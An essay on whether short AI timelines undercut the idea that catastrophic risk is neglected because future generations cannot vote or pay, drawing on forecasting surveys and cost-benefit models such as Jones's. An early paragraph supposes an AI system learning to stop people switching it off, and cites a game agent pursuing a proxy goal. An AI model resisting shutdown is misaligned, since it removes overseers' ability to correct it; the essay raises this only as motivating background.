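# Short AI timelines and catastrophe risk borne by people alive today

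## Why future generations are said to explain the neglect of catastrophic risk

A global catastrophe kills a large part of humanity, and an existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could each cause either. Many philosophers and economists who study such events think that societies spend far too little on preventing them. A standard explanation is that most of the victims would be people who do not exist yet. They cannot vote for safety or pay for it, so people alive today buy less of it than all generations together would want.

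How well future generations explain the neglect of catastrophic risk depends on when the catastrophe would happen. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A short AI timeline is a forecast that it will arrive within about two decades. On a short timeline, the people in danger are mostly alive today, and they have votes, money and the usual reasons to want to stay alive.

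Researchers worry mostly about AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Developers train a system by scoring its outputs, and it is hard to write a score that captures what they want. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley mention a model that researchers trained to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When the researchers moved the coin, the model still headed right. This is harmless in a game, but a system able to act in the wider world could learn that it is less likely to reach its goal if people switch it off, and a capable enough system might succeed in stopping them. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at about 10 per cent, and the chance from all causes at about one in six.

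### People who cannot vote, pay or bargain

The American judge Richard Posner set out an economic approach to such dangers in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, described the book's subject as four risks whose worst cases could end advanced civilisation or do worse. A review by the Center for Effective Government lists asteroids, particle accelerators, abrupt global warming and bioterrorism among them. Posner wanted cost-benefit analysis to guide the response, but he recognised that it was hampered by unknown probabilities, incalculable benefits and disagreement over how much the future matters. Another review, *Thinking about the indeterminate* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, expressed the disagreement as a question: "Should we discount future lives, as we discount future income?"

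A discount rate is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. Economists often use 3 to 5 per cent for income. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh pointed out that if lives are discounted at 5 per cent, one life today outweighs eight billion lives five hundred years from now. Discounting can therefore make future people count for almost nothing, even when an official includes them in the calculation.

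In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that one reason for inaction on existential risk is that most of the people who would benefit from reducing it do not exist yet. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least ten million billion lives of normal length could still come. The eight billion people alive today are less than a millionth of that number, so anyone who paid for safety now would receive only a tiny share of its value. Even a world state "may capture only a small fraction of the benefits", because it would count only those that go to people who already exist. Future people would gladly pay the present generation enormous sums for a little more care, but they have no way to do so.

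In an interview with Andy Fitch about *The Precipice*, Ord said that most people affected by today's government decisions cannot vote, some because they are children and many more because they are not yet alive. He suggested ombudspersons for future generations, perhaps with seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh said that future people "cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages, or compensate us".

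None of these writers treats future generations as the only explanation for the neglect. Bostrom also lists cognitive biases, free-riding, incompetent institutions and moral feelings that don't scale up to very large numbers. Leigh lists five causes, one of which is that future people have no voice.

Whether low spending counts as neglect depends partly on one's moral view. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should be a main concern of present decisions. Ord's version rests on the claim that future people count no less than people alive now. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, illustrated the difference by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see a bigger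 gap between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the gap between the wars was much bigger, because extinction removes all of later history. Someone with a strict person-affecting view would agree with the majority, because on that view extinction is terrible for the people it kills, while people who never exist lose nothing.

Leigh makes the intergenerational part of his account conditional on giving weight to future generations. That condition seems right for the claim that societies spend *too little*, but explaining why they spend little doesn't require it. Living people who care little about distant descendants will spend little on them, whether or not they are wrong to.

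### Sharing across borders and sharing across time

These accounts combine two ideas from economics, externalities and public goods. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. For example, a dye works that empties its vats into a river saves on disposal, but the fishermen downstream lose their catch. In an intergenerational externality, the people affected live later than those who made the decision. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. A street lamp lights the pavement even for neighbours who refused to pay for it, so each neighbour is somewhat tempted to let the others pay.

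The problem of sharing benefits between countries can occur without the problem of sharing them between generations, and the reverse is also true. An asteroid due to strike in five years would threaten every country, but later generations would hardly affect the question of who should pay to stop it, since people alive today have enough at stake. A single country that pumps its aquifer dry over two centuries wrongs its own descendants but no foreigners. Human survival involves both problems. Bostrom's remark about the world state distinguishes them, because a world state would end the sharing of benefits between countries but not between generations.

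Suppose ten equal countries face a danger, and a safety measure is worth $1,000 billion to humanity over all time. People alive now would receive $100 billion of that, or $10 billion in each country. If the measure costs $50 billion, a world government serving only the living would buy it, but no single country would, because most of the benefit to the living goes to other countries. If it costs $200 billion, even the world government would refuse, although the measure is worth five times its price, because most of the benefit goes to future generations. Now suppose the danger is closer, so that the living would gain $400 billion from the measure. The world government would then buy it at either price, but a country acting alone would gain only $40 billion and would not buy it even at the lower price.

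So a nearer date can cure the intergenerational problem completely and change nothing about what governments do.

### Gardiner's three problems

In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, Gardiner (2006) made the same separation for climate change, which he described as three problems at once: global, intergenerational and theoretical.

The global problem arises because greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere wherever they come from, many separate agents emit them, and no world government exists to make those agents stop. Every country would rather that all countries cut emissions than that none did, but each would also rather not cut its own, whatever the others do. Gardiner saw some hope of solving this problem, because countries that deal with each other over trade and security can in principle agree on sanctions and enforce them.

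The intergenerational problem lacks that way out. By one estimate that Gardiner cites, 17 to 33 per cent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the air in a thousand years, so the living get the cheap energy while later people get most of the damage. To isolate the difficulty, Gardiner imagined generations that never overlap. Almost every generation would prefer that all of them restrain their pollution, but each does better by polluting. The first generation gains nothing from the bargain, because there is no earlier generation whose restraint could benefit it. If it pollutes, the next has no reason to hold back, and the same is true of each generation after that. Nobody can enforce restraint through sanctions either, because the generations are never alive together. Gardiner calls this one-sided power a "tyranny of the contemporary", according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical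 Reviews* of his later book, which shares the paper's title.

The theoretical problem is that existing moral and political theories deal poorly with scientific uncertainty, fairness between generations, and people whose existence depends on present decisions. Gardiner feared that this problem, combined with the global and intergenerational ones, makes self-deception easy. A generation can dwell on how hard it is to get other countries to agree, and so avoid noticing that it is leaving the harm to later generations.

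Gardiner concedes in a note that real generations overlap, but says this complicates the picture without resolving the basic problem. That is plausible for carbon dioxide, because so much of the harm will come centuries after any overlap. If AI timelines are short, the people who decide how much to spend on safety are mostly the same people who would die first if they spent too little.

### The argument from short timelines

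The argument that follows from this runs in five steps.

1. The intergenerational explanation traces low spending to the fact that the people who would gain from prevention are mostly later people, who cannot vote, pay or bargain.
2. It works only so far as living people have little of their own at stake.
3. If transformative AI arrives within about two decades, and a catastrophe comes with it or soon after, a large share of the people alive today would be among the victims.
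4. Many of these people can vote, pay and bargain, and they have selfish reasons to do so.
5. So the shorter the timeline, the less of the low spending the intergenerational explanation accounts for, and the more of it needs some other cause.

A defender of the explanation can object, correctly, that short timelines barely change the proportions. Extinction in 2040 would still prevent the ten million billion lives in Bostrom's estimate, and the living would still be less than a millionth of the total. This limits what the short-timelines argument can show. Spending might fall short of what the living would want for their own sakes, or of what all generations together would want. Short timelines raise the first standard a great deal but give the living no new reason to go beyond it, so the absence of future generations can still explain why spending stays below the second. Gardiner drew the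 corresponding distinction for climate change, warning that a generation may solve the problem its own members share and still do much less than the problem it shares with its successors requires. The short-timelines argument concerns only a shortfall below the first standard, which Shulman and Thornley believe exists even if future generations do not matter at all.

The third step also depends on catastrophe coming soon after AI arrives. AI could transform the economy in the 2030s but not cause a catastrophe until 2120. The fourth step assumes slightly too much as well. Ord's voteless majority includes children, who are alive and in danger, although their parents can vote. In any one country, it also includes nearly everyone who lives elsewhere.

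Discounting strengthens the argument. At 5 per cent a year, a harm a century away keeps less than 1 per cent of its weight, while a harm ten years away keeps about 61 per cent. An official who applies the ordinary discount rate for income and gives no weight to future generations should still take seriously a catastrophe that may be a decade away.

In climate ethics, Gardiner's chapter *Saved by Disaster?* asked a similar question: whether abrupt climate change would remove the usual causes of political inertia by bringing the damage forward. He doubted it. The living may have a stronger motive to adapt, but their adaptation may conflict with the interests of later people. Where they could still prevent the change, they would have a motive to do so only if enough of the effects of their own emissions fell within the period they care about, and that calculation ignores the effects on others.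 His doubts apply only partly to AI. A flood wall can protect one generation at the next one's expense, but it is hard to see how the living could save themselves from extinction without also saving their descendants.

If catastrophic risk is neglected because much of the harm would fall on future generations, spending to reduce the chance or severity of an AI catastrophe should rise as the date when people expect one gets closer. The response should be strongest once that date falls within the lifetimes of those in charge. Gardiner writes in *Paris in a Stormy Climate* (2026) that his analysis predicts climate measures that protect older generations and especially the elite, along with an appearance of progress. If decision-makers behave this way, a danger expected in the 2030s should move them to act, but some of what they do may be for show, so money and enforceable rules are better evidence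 of a response than pledges. The new money should also favour some projects over others. Shulman and Thornley single out refuges, built to help civilisation recover after a catastrophe, as doing little for the present generation, so a nearer date gives people alive today hardly any selfish reason to build more of them.

Gardiner insists that events could have falsified his account of climate politics, and they could also falsify the prediction about AI. The most damaging finding would be a large group of people who have come to expect transformative AI within their lifetimes, think it might well kill them, and support no more spending on mitigation than they did when they thought it was a century off. This would mean that future generations' inability to speak for themselves was probably never the main reason spending was low. The argument itself would be undermined if its second step were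 false and people paid as readily to reduce dangers to their remote descendants as dangers to themselves. A rise in spending would be harder to interpret. As AI comes closer, it also becomes more capable and the industry grows, so mitigation could attract more money simply because the danger is easier to see or more money is available. Mitigation spending as a share of what developers spend on building AI is a better measure than dollars alone.

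Spending could stay low for other reasons, even among people who know their own lives are at risk. A near date may not change what people believe, or it may change their beliefs but not what they ask of their governments. Each country and company may leave the others to pay for prevention. Governments may get more credit for relief after a disaster than for preventing one, because nobody sees a disaster that was prevented. People whom AI might kill also stand to gain from it, perhaps a great deal, and may prefer to take the risk.

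## How much of the harm would fall on people alive today

One premise of the argument from short timelines is that a large share of the people an AI catastrophe would kill are already alive. Whether this is true depends on when the catastrophe happens, and forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive differ by decades.

### When transformative AI might arrive

Forecasters usually give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, rather than for transformative AI. Each group sets its own threshold for what counts as AGI.

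*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the newest broad survey. The institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. In April and May 2026 it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this happening before 2100. If it does happen by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

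The 2050 date leaves out the one-in-five chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that included, the chance of AGI is about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the date with even odds is nearer 2057. The chance of a short timeline, with arrival by about 2046, is roughly one in three. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of two separate questions.

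The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance to level 9 or above. A technology that matched the industrial revolution would probably fall between electricity and agriculture, so these experts seem to put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at a third or more. That is well above the 20 per cent chance they gave to AGI by 2039. Perhaps they expect AI to transform the economy before it meets the definition of AGI, or their answers are somewhat inconsistent.

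People who follow AI closely tend to expect AGI sooner. In February 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Both dates had moved two years later over the previous year, although in 2020 the median was 50 years away. The site's definition requires robotic skills but not the ability to carry out long projects, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

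In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave median forecasts of mid-2028 and mid-2030 respectively for an "automated coder", meaning AI so capable that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By August the group had moved its dates slightly earlier. One member thought the probabilities from the group's model felt too confident and lowered them to 60 per cent by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down. An automated coder would also be a narrower achievement than AGI.

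Older surveys of AI researchers gave later dates. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined answers put the chance that unaided machines could outperform humans at every possible task at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. The 50 per cent date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. It also depended heavily on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the median was more than 69 years later when the question was about "full automation of labor". Nobody has convincingly explained why automating every occupation should take so much longer than automating every task.

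Some evidence favours the earlier dates. According to 80,000 Hours, AI researchers in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The median forecasts were between three and four hours, and a model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

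One group of forecasters with unusually short timelines has done better. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the participants expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90 per cent by 2040, and their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. But all these forecasts are about what AI can do. Transforming an economy also takes factories, robots and customers, and forecasters who were right about one year's test scores may be wrong about those.

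### How likely a catastrophe is

The best-known estimates of the danger come from the same 2023 survey of AI authors. Katja Grace, who led it, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the survey asked about human extinction or a similarly bad outcome in four ways. The median answer was 5 per cent for three of the questions and 10 per cent for the other. The median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so an excess of worried researchers cannot explain the result. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and her FAQ lists those results as "coming soon".

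The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer estimates, given by its panel in May and June 2026, of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. If progress to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

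The two surveys do not form a trend, because their questions covered different outcomes. Grace's covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which might leave everyone alive, while the institute's covered disasters that most of humanity would survive. The institute's question is more useful for counting victims because it is about deaths and specifies dates.

Ord's figure of 10 per cent over a century would also be higher on a short timeline. Shulman and Thornley explain that it is the product of a 50 per cent chance of human-level AGI by 2120 and a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives. Someone who accepted his reasoning but was sure AGI would arrive by 2040 would put the risk at about 20 per cent.

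Shulman and Thornley assume the risk is spread evenly over time. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a 17 per cent risk over the century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. After allowing for survivors and for deaths from other causes, they conclude that an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They acknowledge that the critical period for AI may be more than a decade off, which would make the figure too high. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, the figure may be too low.

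### The share of victims who are already alive

Let S(t) be the share of people living in year *t* who were already alive in 2026. If a catastrophe in year *t* kills people of all ages at the same rate, S(t) is also the share of those killed who were alive in 2026.

About 130 million people are born each year, and roughly 125 million of them survive their early years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, so the world's population of 8.3 billion is growing by nearly 70 million a year. By 2035 it should be about 8.9 billion. Some 1.1 billion of those people will have been born in the nine years until then, and the other 7.8 billion, or 87 per cent, are already alive today. The table repeats this estimate for other years, using population totals close to the United Nations' medium projection.

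| Year of catastrophe | World population | Already alive in 2026 | Share of deaths, S(t) | Average years left: alive in 2026 / born later | Share of life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8.6 billion | 8.1 billion | 94% | 43 / 75 | 90% |
| 2035 | 8.9 billion | 7.8 billion | 87% | 40 / 73 | 79% |
| 2045 | 9.4 billion | 7.0 billion | 75% | 34 / 70 | 59% |
| 2060 | 10.0 billion | 5.8 billion | 58% | 26 / 63 | 36% |
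| 2080 | 10.3 billion | 3.5 billion | 34% | 17 / 55 | 14% |

These figures could easily be off by a few points, and by more for the later years. The years of life left are rough averages that assume life expectancy at birth rises from about 75 to about 80 by 2080.

The last column falls faster than S(t) because people born after 2026 will be the youngest and have the most years left to live. In 2045 they will be a quarter of the population but will have about two-fifths of the remaining life-years. People alive today would make up most of the dead in a catastrophe before the late 2060s, but they would lose most of the life-years only if it happened before about 2050.

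Shulman and Thornley cite a calculation by Thornley that about 80 per cent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans alive in 2025. The calculation multiplies the projected number of Americans at each age by the number of years people of that age can expect to live, then adds up the results. Everyone aged ten or over in 2035 was alive in 2025, so the calculation counts their life-years as the share belonging to people alive now.

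Shulman and Thornley put the loss from a catastrophe in 2033 at about 14.6 billion American life-years, or around 42 years each for 350 million people. If 11 per cent of Americans in 2035 are under ten and have about 75 years ahead of them, their share of the loss is roughly 0.11 × 75 ÷ 42, or 20 per cent.

The projected number of Americans aged ten or over in 2035 is 6.45 per cent smaller than the whole population in 2025, and Shulman and Thornley treat the difference as deaths. Population projections normally include immigrants, who would offset some of the deaths, so the true death rate is probably higher. This has little effect on the 80 per cent figure, since nearly all of those immigrants are already alive today in other countries.

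All these life-year figures assume that people would otherwise have lived ordinary lifespans. Bostrom considers a case in which superintelligent AI holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people of any age about 1,400 more years on average. A 60-year-old would then have as many years to lose, on average, as a baby, and the share of lost life-years belonging to people alive today would rise to S(t).

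### Averaging over arrival dates

Nobody knows when a catastrophe would happen, so we have to average the share of harm falling on people alive today over possible years. The table below assumes that any catastrophe would happen in the year transformative AI arrives. Each row spreads the probability of arrival over the five years listed in the previous table.

| Forecast | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2060 | 2080 | Share of deaths | Share of life-years |
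|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 45% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 83% | 73% |
| Middling | 5% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 66% | 50% |
| Long | 0% | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 31% |

The short forecast is close to Metaculus's. The middle one follows the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, and the long one reflects the view that even 2060 is too early. Under the short forecast, the share of deaths that would fall on people alive today is 0.45 × 94 + 0.25 × 87 + 0.15 × 75 + 0.10 × 58 + 0.05 × 34, or about 83 per cent.

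People alive today account for half of the expected deaths even under the long forecast. Human lives are long compared with the gap between forecasters' dates, so most of the deaths would fall on people not yet born only if the catastrophe came very late. The share of lost life-years that falls on people alive today is more sensitive to the date, dropping from about three-quarters under the short forecast to less than a third under the long one.

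The weak point is the assumption that catastrophe would come as soon as advanced AI arrives. The institute's experts don't seem to believe this. Even in their rapid scenario, where AI outperforms the best humans by 2030, half of the century's risk falls after 2050. If the risk up to 2030 is placed in 2028, the risk between 2030 and 2050 in 2040, and the rest in 2075, people alive today account for about 62 per cent of expected deaths.

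In the slow scenario, people alive today make up about 61 per cent of the victims, because half of that smaller risk also falls after 2050. So if the experts are right, faster progress would make the danger to them about five times greater but hardly change their share of the victims. The respondents may not have thought hard about how the risk they estimated was spread over the century. But a forecast that AI will arrive soon does not by itself show that any catastrophe would happen soon, and the 83 per cent figure depends on both.

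### Voters, foreigners and people who would never be born

Even on a short timeline, most of the harm would not necessarily fall on any one country's present voters, because the people alive today include children, and most are citizens of other countries.

In the United States, about 245 million of some 340 million residents are citizens old enough to vote. Perhaps 215 million of those will still be alive in 2035. If a catastrophe killed everyone that year, they would make up about 59 per cent of American deaths but only 2.4 per cent of deaths worldwide. Because they are all adults now, their share of American life-years lost would be smaller, probably around two-fifths. If the catastrophe came in 2045, they would make up about half of American deaths. So the claim that present voters would bear most of the harm holds for American deaths in the next couple of decades, but not for almost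 any other measure.

Many of the children in these figures will be able to vote before any catastrophe in the 2040s. An American who is eight today, for example, can vote in 2036. Foreigners, however, will not gain a vote in American elections just because time passes.

The claim is much further from true if people who would never be born count as victims, as they do from what Bostrom calls an impersonal perspective. A person-affecting view can count babies born before the catastrophe without much difficulty, at least if they would have been born anyway, because they would be alive to be killed. It is harder for such a view to count the generations that would have followed an extinction, because those people would never exist.

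On an impersonal view, most of the harm of extinction falls on people who are not alive today, even if humanity had only another century left and would never have reached Bostrom's ten million billion future lives. If humanity would otherwise have continued with 130 million births a year, the people prevented from being born by an extinction in 2035 would outnumber the 8.9 billion dead after about 68 years. Measured in life-years, their loss would exceed that of the dead after about 40 years. A catastrophe that killed five billion people would prevent fewer births, and fewer still if the population recovered, so the living might bear most of the harm even on an impersonal view.

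The number of victims depends on who is counted. Counting only one country's current voters gives a few hundred million people at most, or closer to a billion in India. Counting everyone alive at the time of the catastrophe gives about nine billion, most of whom are already alive today if it happens soon. If people who would never be born are also counted, those alive at the time would be a small minority, whenever it happens.

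### What matters for a voter's own incentives

For the argument about political incentives, the small count is enough. Suppose a woman of 40 is deciding whether to support a tax for AI safety, and she cares only about herself. For each year in which a catastrophe might happen, her expected loss is

*chance of a catastrophe that year × chance she is still alive × chance it kills her × years she would otherwise have had.*

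This does not depend on the number of other victims. Even if future generations would lose a million times as much as she would, her own loss would be just as large, and she would have just as much reason to pay to avoid it.

This also means that S(t) describes the victims but isn't quite the right number for predicting what voters will do. S(t) falls partly because new people are born, but a living person cares about their own chance of still being alive, which births don't change. Of the 8.3 billion people alive in 2026, about 94 per cent should be alive in 2035, 85 per cent in 2045, 69 per cent in 2060 and 43 per cent in 2080. Averaged over the arrival dates above, the chance that a typical person is alive when AI arrives is about 89 per cent on the short forecast and 60 per cent on the long one.

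That difference is smaller than the argument from short timelines might suggest. Even on the long forecast, most people alive today would live to see transformative AI, so harm to future generations could not explain the neglect of AI risk as easily as it could explain the neglect of carbon dioxide that stays in the air for a thousand years.

The difference is much larger for older voters. An American aged 50 has roughly a 98 per cent chance of being alive in 2030, 95 per cent in 2035, 85 per cent in 2045 and 50 per cent in 2060, and almost no chance in 2080. This gives them an 86 per cent chance of being alive when AI arrives on the short forecast, but only about 33 per cent on the long one. For an American aged 20, the chance is about 97 per cent on the short forecast and 82 per cent on the long one. Young voters have had a selfish reason to worry about AI under almost any forecast. If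 people respond to their own risk, a move from long timelines to short ones should change the views of people over 50 the most.

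## How much spending the interests of living people would justify

Economists convert small changes in the risk of death into money, so they can compare what AI safety is worth to a selfish person with what a safety programme costs. The usual conversion implies that people alive today should want substantial prevention. However, the largest published figures for AI are too high, and the right figure depends mostly on how much risk the money would remove, which nobody has measured.

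### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life.

Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. They can also look at what people spend on bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags, or at the extra wages employers have to pay for dangerous work such as servicing nuclear reactors. According to Shulman and Thornley, American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European ones tend to use surveys. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

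These values come from studies of small risks and don't carry over directly to large ones. Few people would agree to die for $10 million, and nobody on an ordinary income could pay $5 million to escape an even chance of death. A 1 per cent risk from AI is a hundred times larger than the 1 in 10,000 risk in a typical study. At $10 million a life, avoiding it would be worth $100,000, more than most people earn in a year. Anyone who applies the method to AI therefore has to allow for people running short of money as they pay more.

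### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley applied the method to a ten-year package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

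1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe would kill any given American with a probability of at least 5/9. Cutting the chance of one by 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
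4. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years, a discount rate of 7 per cent reduces this to $646 billion.
5. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025, which leaves about $517 billion.

The package therefore passes the test even if nobody born after 2025 counts. It would break even for living Americans if it lowered the risk by 0.077 percentage points. The first four steps are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit to all Americans is about $8 trillion, or twenty times the cost.

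The figure of 0.1 percentage points is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match everything we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but they did not calculate it from the effects of the separate measures.

Of the $320 billion in itemised costs, up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. About $300 billion would go on pandemics, mostly for vaccines, protective equipment and a network that checks waste water for new pathogens. On the same cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI is worth spending for living Americans if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000.

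### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones considered AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) and reached much larger sums. He began with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back economic activity to avoid the disease. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade or two, so a similar sacrifice might be worth making.

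Jones doesn't rely on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 per cent was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that Americans would have given up 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a death rate of 0.44 per cent. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) pointed out in *Existential AI risk* that a country that prevents human extinction cannot keep the benefit for itself. In the pandemic, by contrast, people who stayed at home protected themselves first, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first.

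In Jones's model, a typical person has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on safety and consumes the rest, *c*. After *T* years there is a single moment of danger, when AI kills everyone with probability *δ(x)*. The person chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

*u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V*

Here *u(c)* is the satisfaction from consuming now, *V* is the value of the life that remains after the danger has passed, and *β* discounts it for the delay. At the best level of spending,

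*u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V*

When a person spends one more dollar on reducing the risk, they lose the satisfaction they would have got from consuming it. The benefit is the reduction in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. If the lost satisfaction is larger than the benefit even for the first dollar, the person should spend nothing.

Jones rearranges this condition to get a quick estimate. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, then *s / (1 − s)* equals the product of three numbers: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, the risk itself, and the value of life in years of consumption. He takes 0.01 for the first and 1 per cent for the second. For the third he divides $10 million by average American consumption of $56,000, which gives about 180. The product is 0.018, which implies spending about 1.8 per cent of GDP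 on safety.

For his main results he specifies how money lowers the risk:

*δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)*

Before any spending, the risk is *δ₀*. Spending can remove at most a share *φ* of it, and each additional dollar removes slightly less than the last. The value of *α* is set by how much of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on safety.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations |
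|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger | 10 | 5–20 |
| Discount rate | about 1% a year | fixed |
| Weight on future generations | none | none |

He also assumes that giving up a dollar hurts more as people get poorer. Someone who has already given up 15.8 per cent of their consumption minds losing the next dollar about 40 per cent more than the first.

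Under the baseline assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. It falls to 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 per cent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The average optimum was 8.1 per cent of GDP. The optimum was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

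Slides that Jones presented in August 2025 use the same equations and baseline. In January 2026 he told Dave Gilson of Stanford's business school that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). The abstract of his published chapter also keeps the 1 per cent figure for most scenarios.

### Ten years of benefit for one year of cost

The baseline can be checked in dollars. One year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, and according to Jones's slides, spending all of it would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, much less than the $85,000 it would cost, so the spending would not be justified. Yet the 15.8 per cent implies spending even more, over a year and a half of GDP in total.

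The gap arises because Jones's model counts ten years of spending when calculating the effect on risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which removes two-thirds of the removable risk, the figure he reports. For the cost, he compares the value of life with the consumption people give up in a single year. This has the same effect as counting all ten years of lost consumption but valuing each life at $100 million.

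Solving Jones's equation in this way reproduces his results for dangers 5, 10 and 20 years away. If people pay for all ten years and a life is worth $10 million, optimal spending in the baseline case is zero. The first dollar then returns 42 cents' worth of safety, after Jones's allowances for ageing and discounting. Even that estimate is high, because the model treats GDP per person as equal to consumption per person. At $85,000 per person, the first dollar returns 28 cents' worth.

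The next table solves the same equation under other assumptions. The right-hand column charges people for every year in which they pay.

| Assumption changed from the baseline | Share of GDP a year, Jones's method | Share of GDP a year, all ten years charged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| Risk of 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| Money 20 times as effective | 3.2% | 1.5% |

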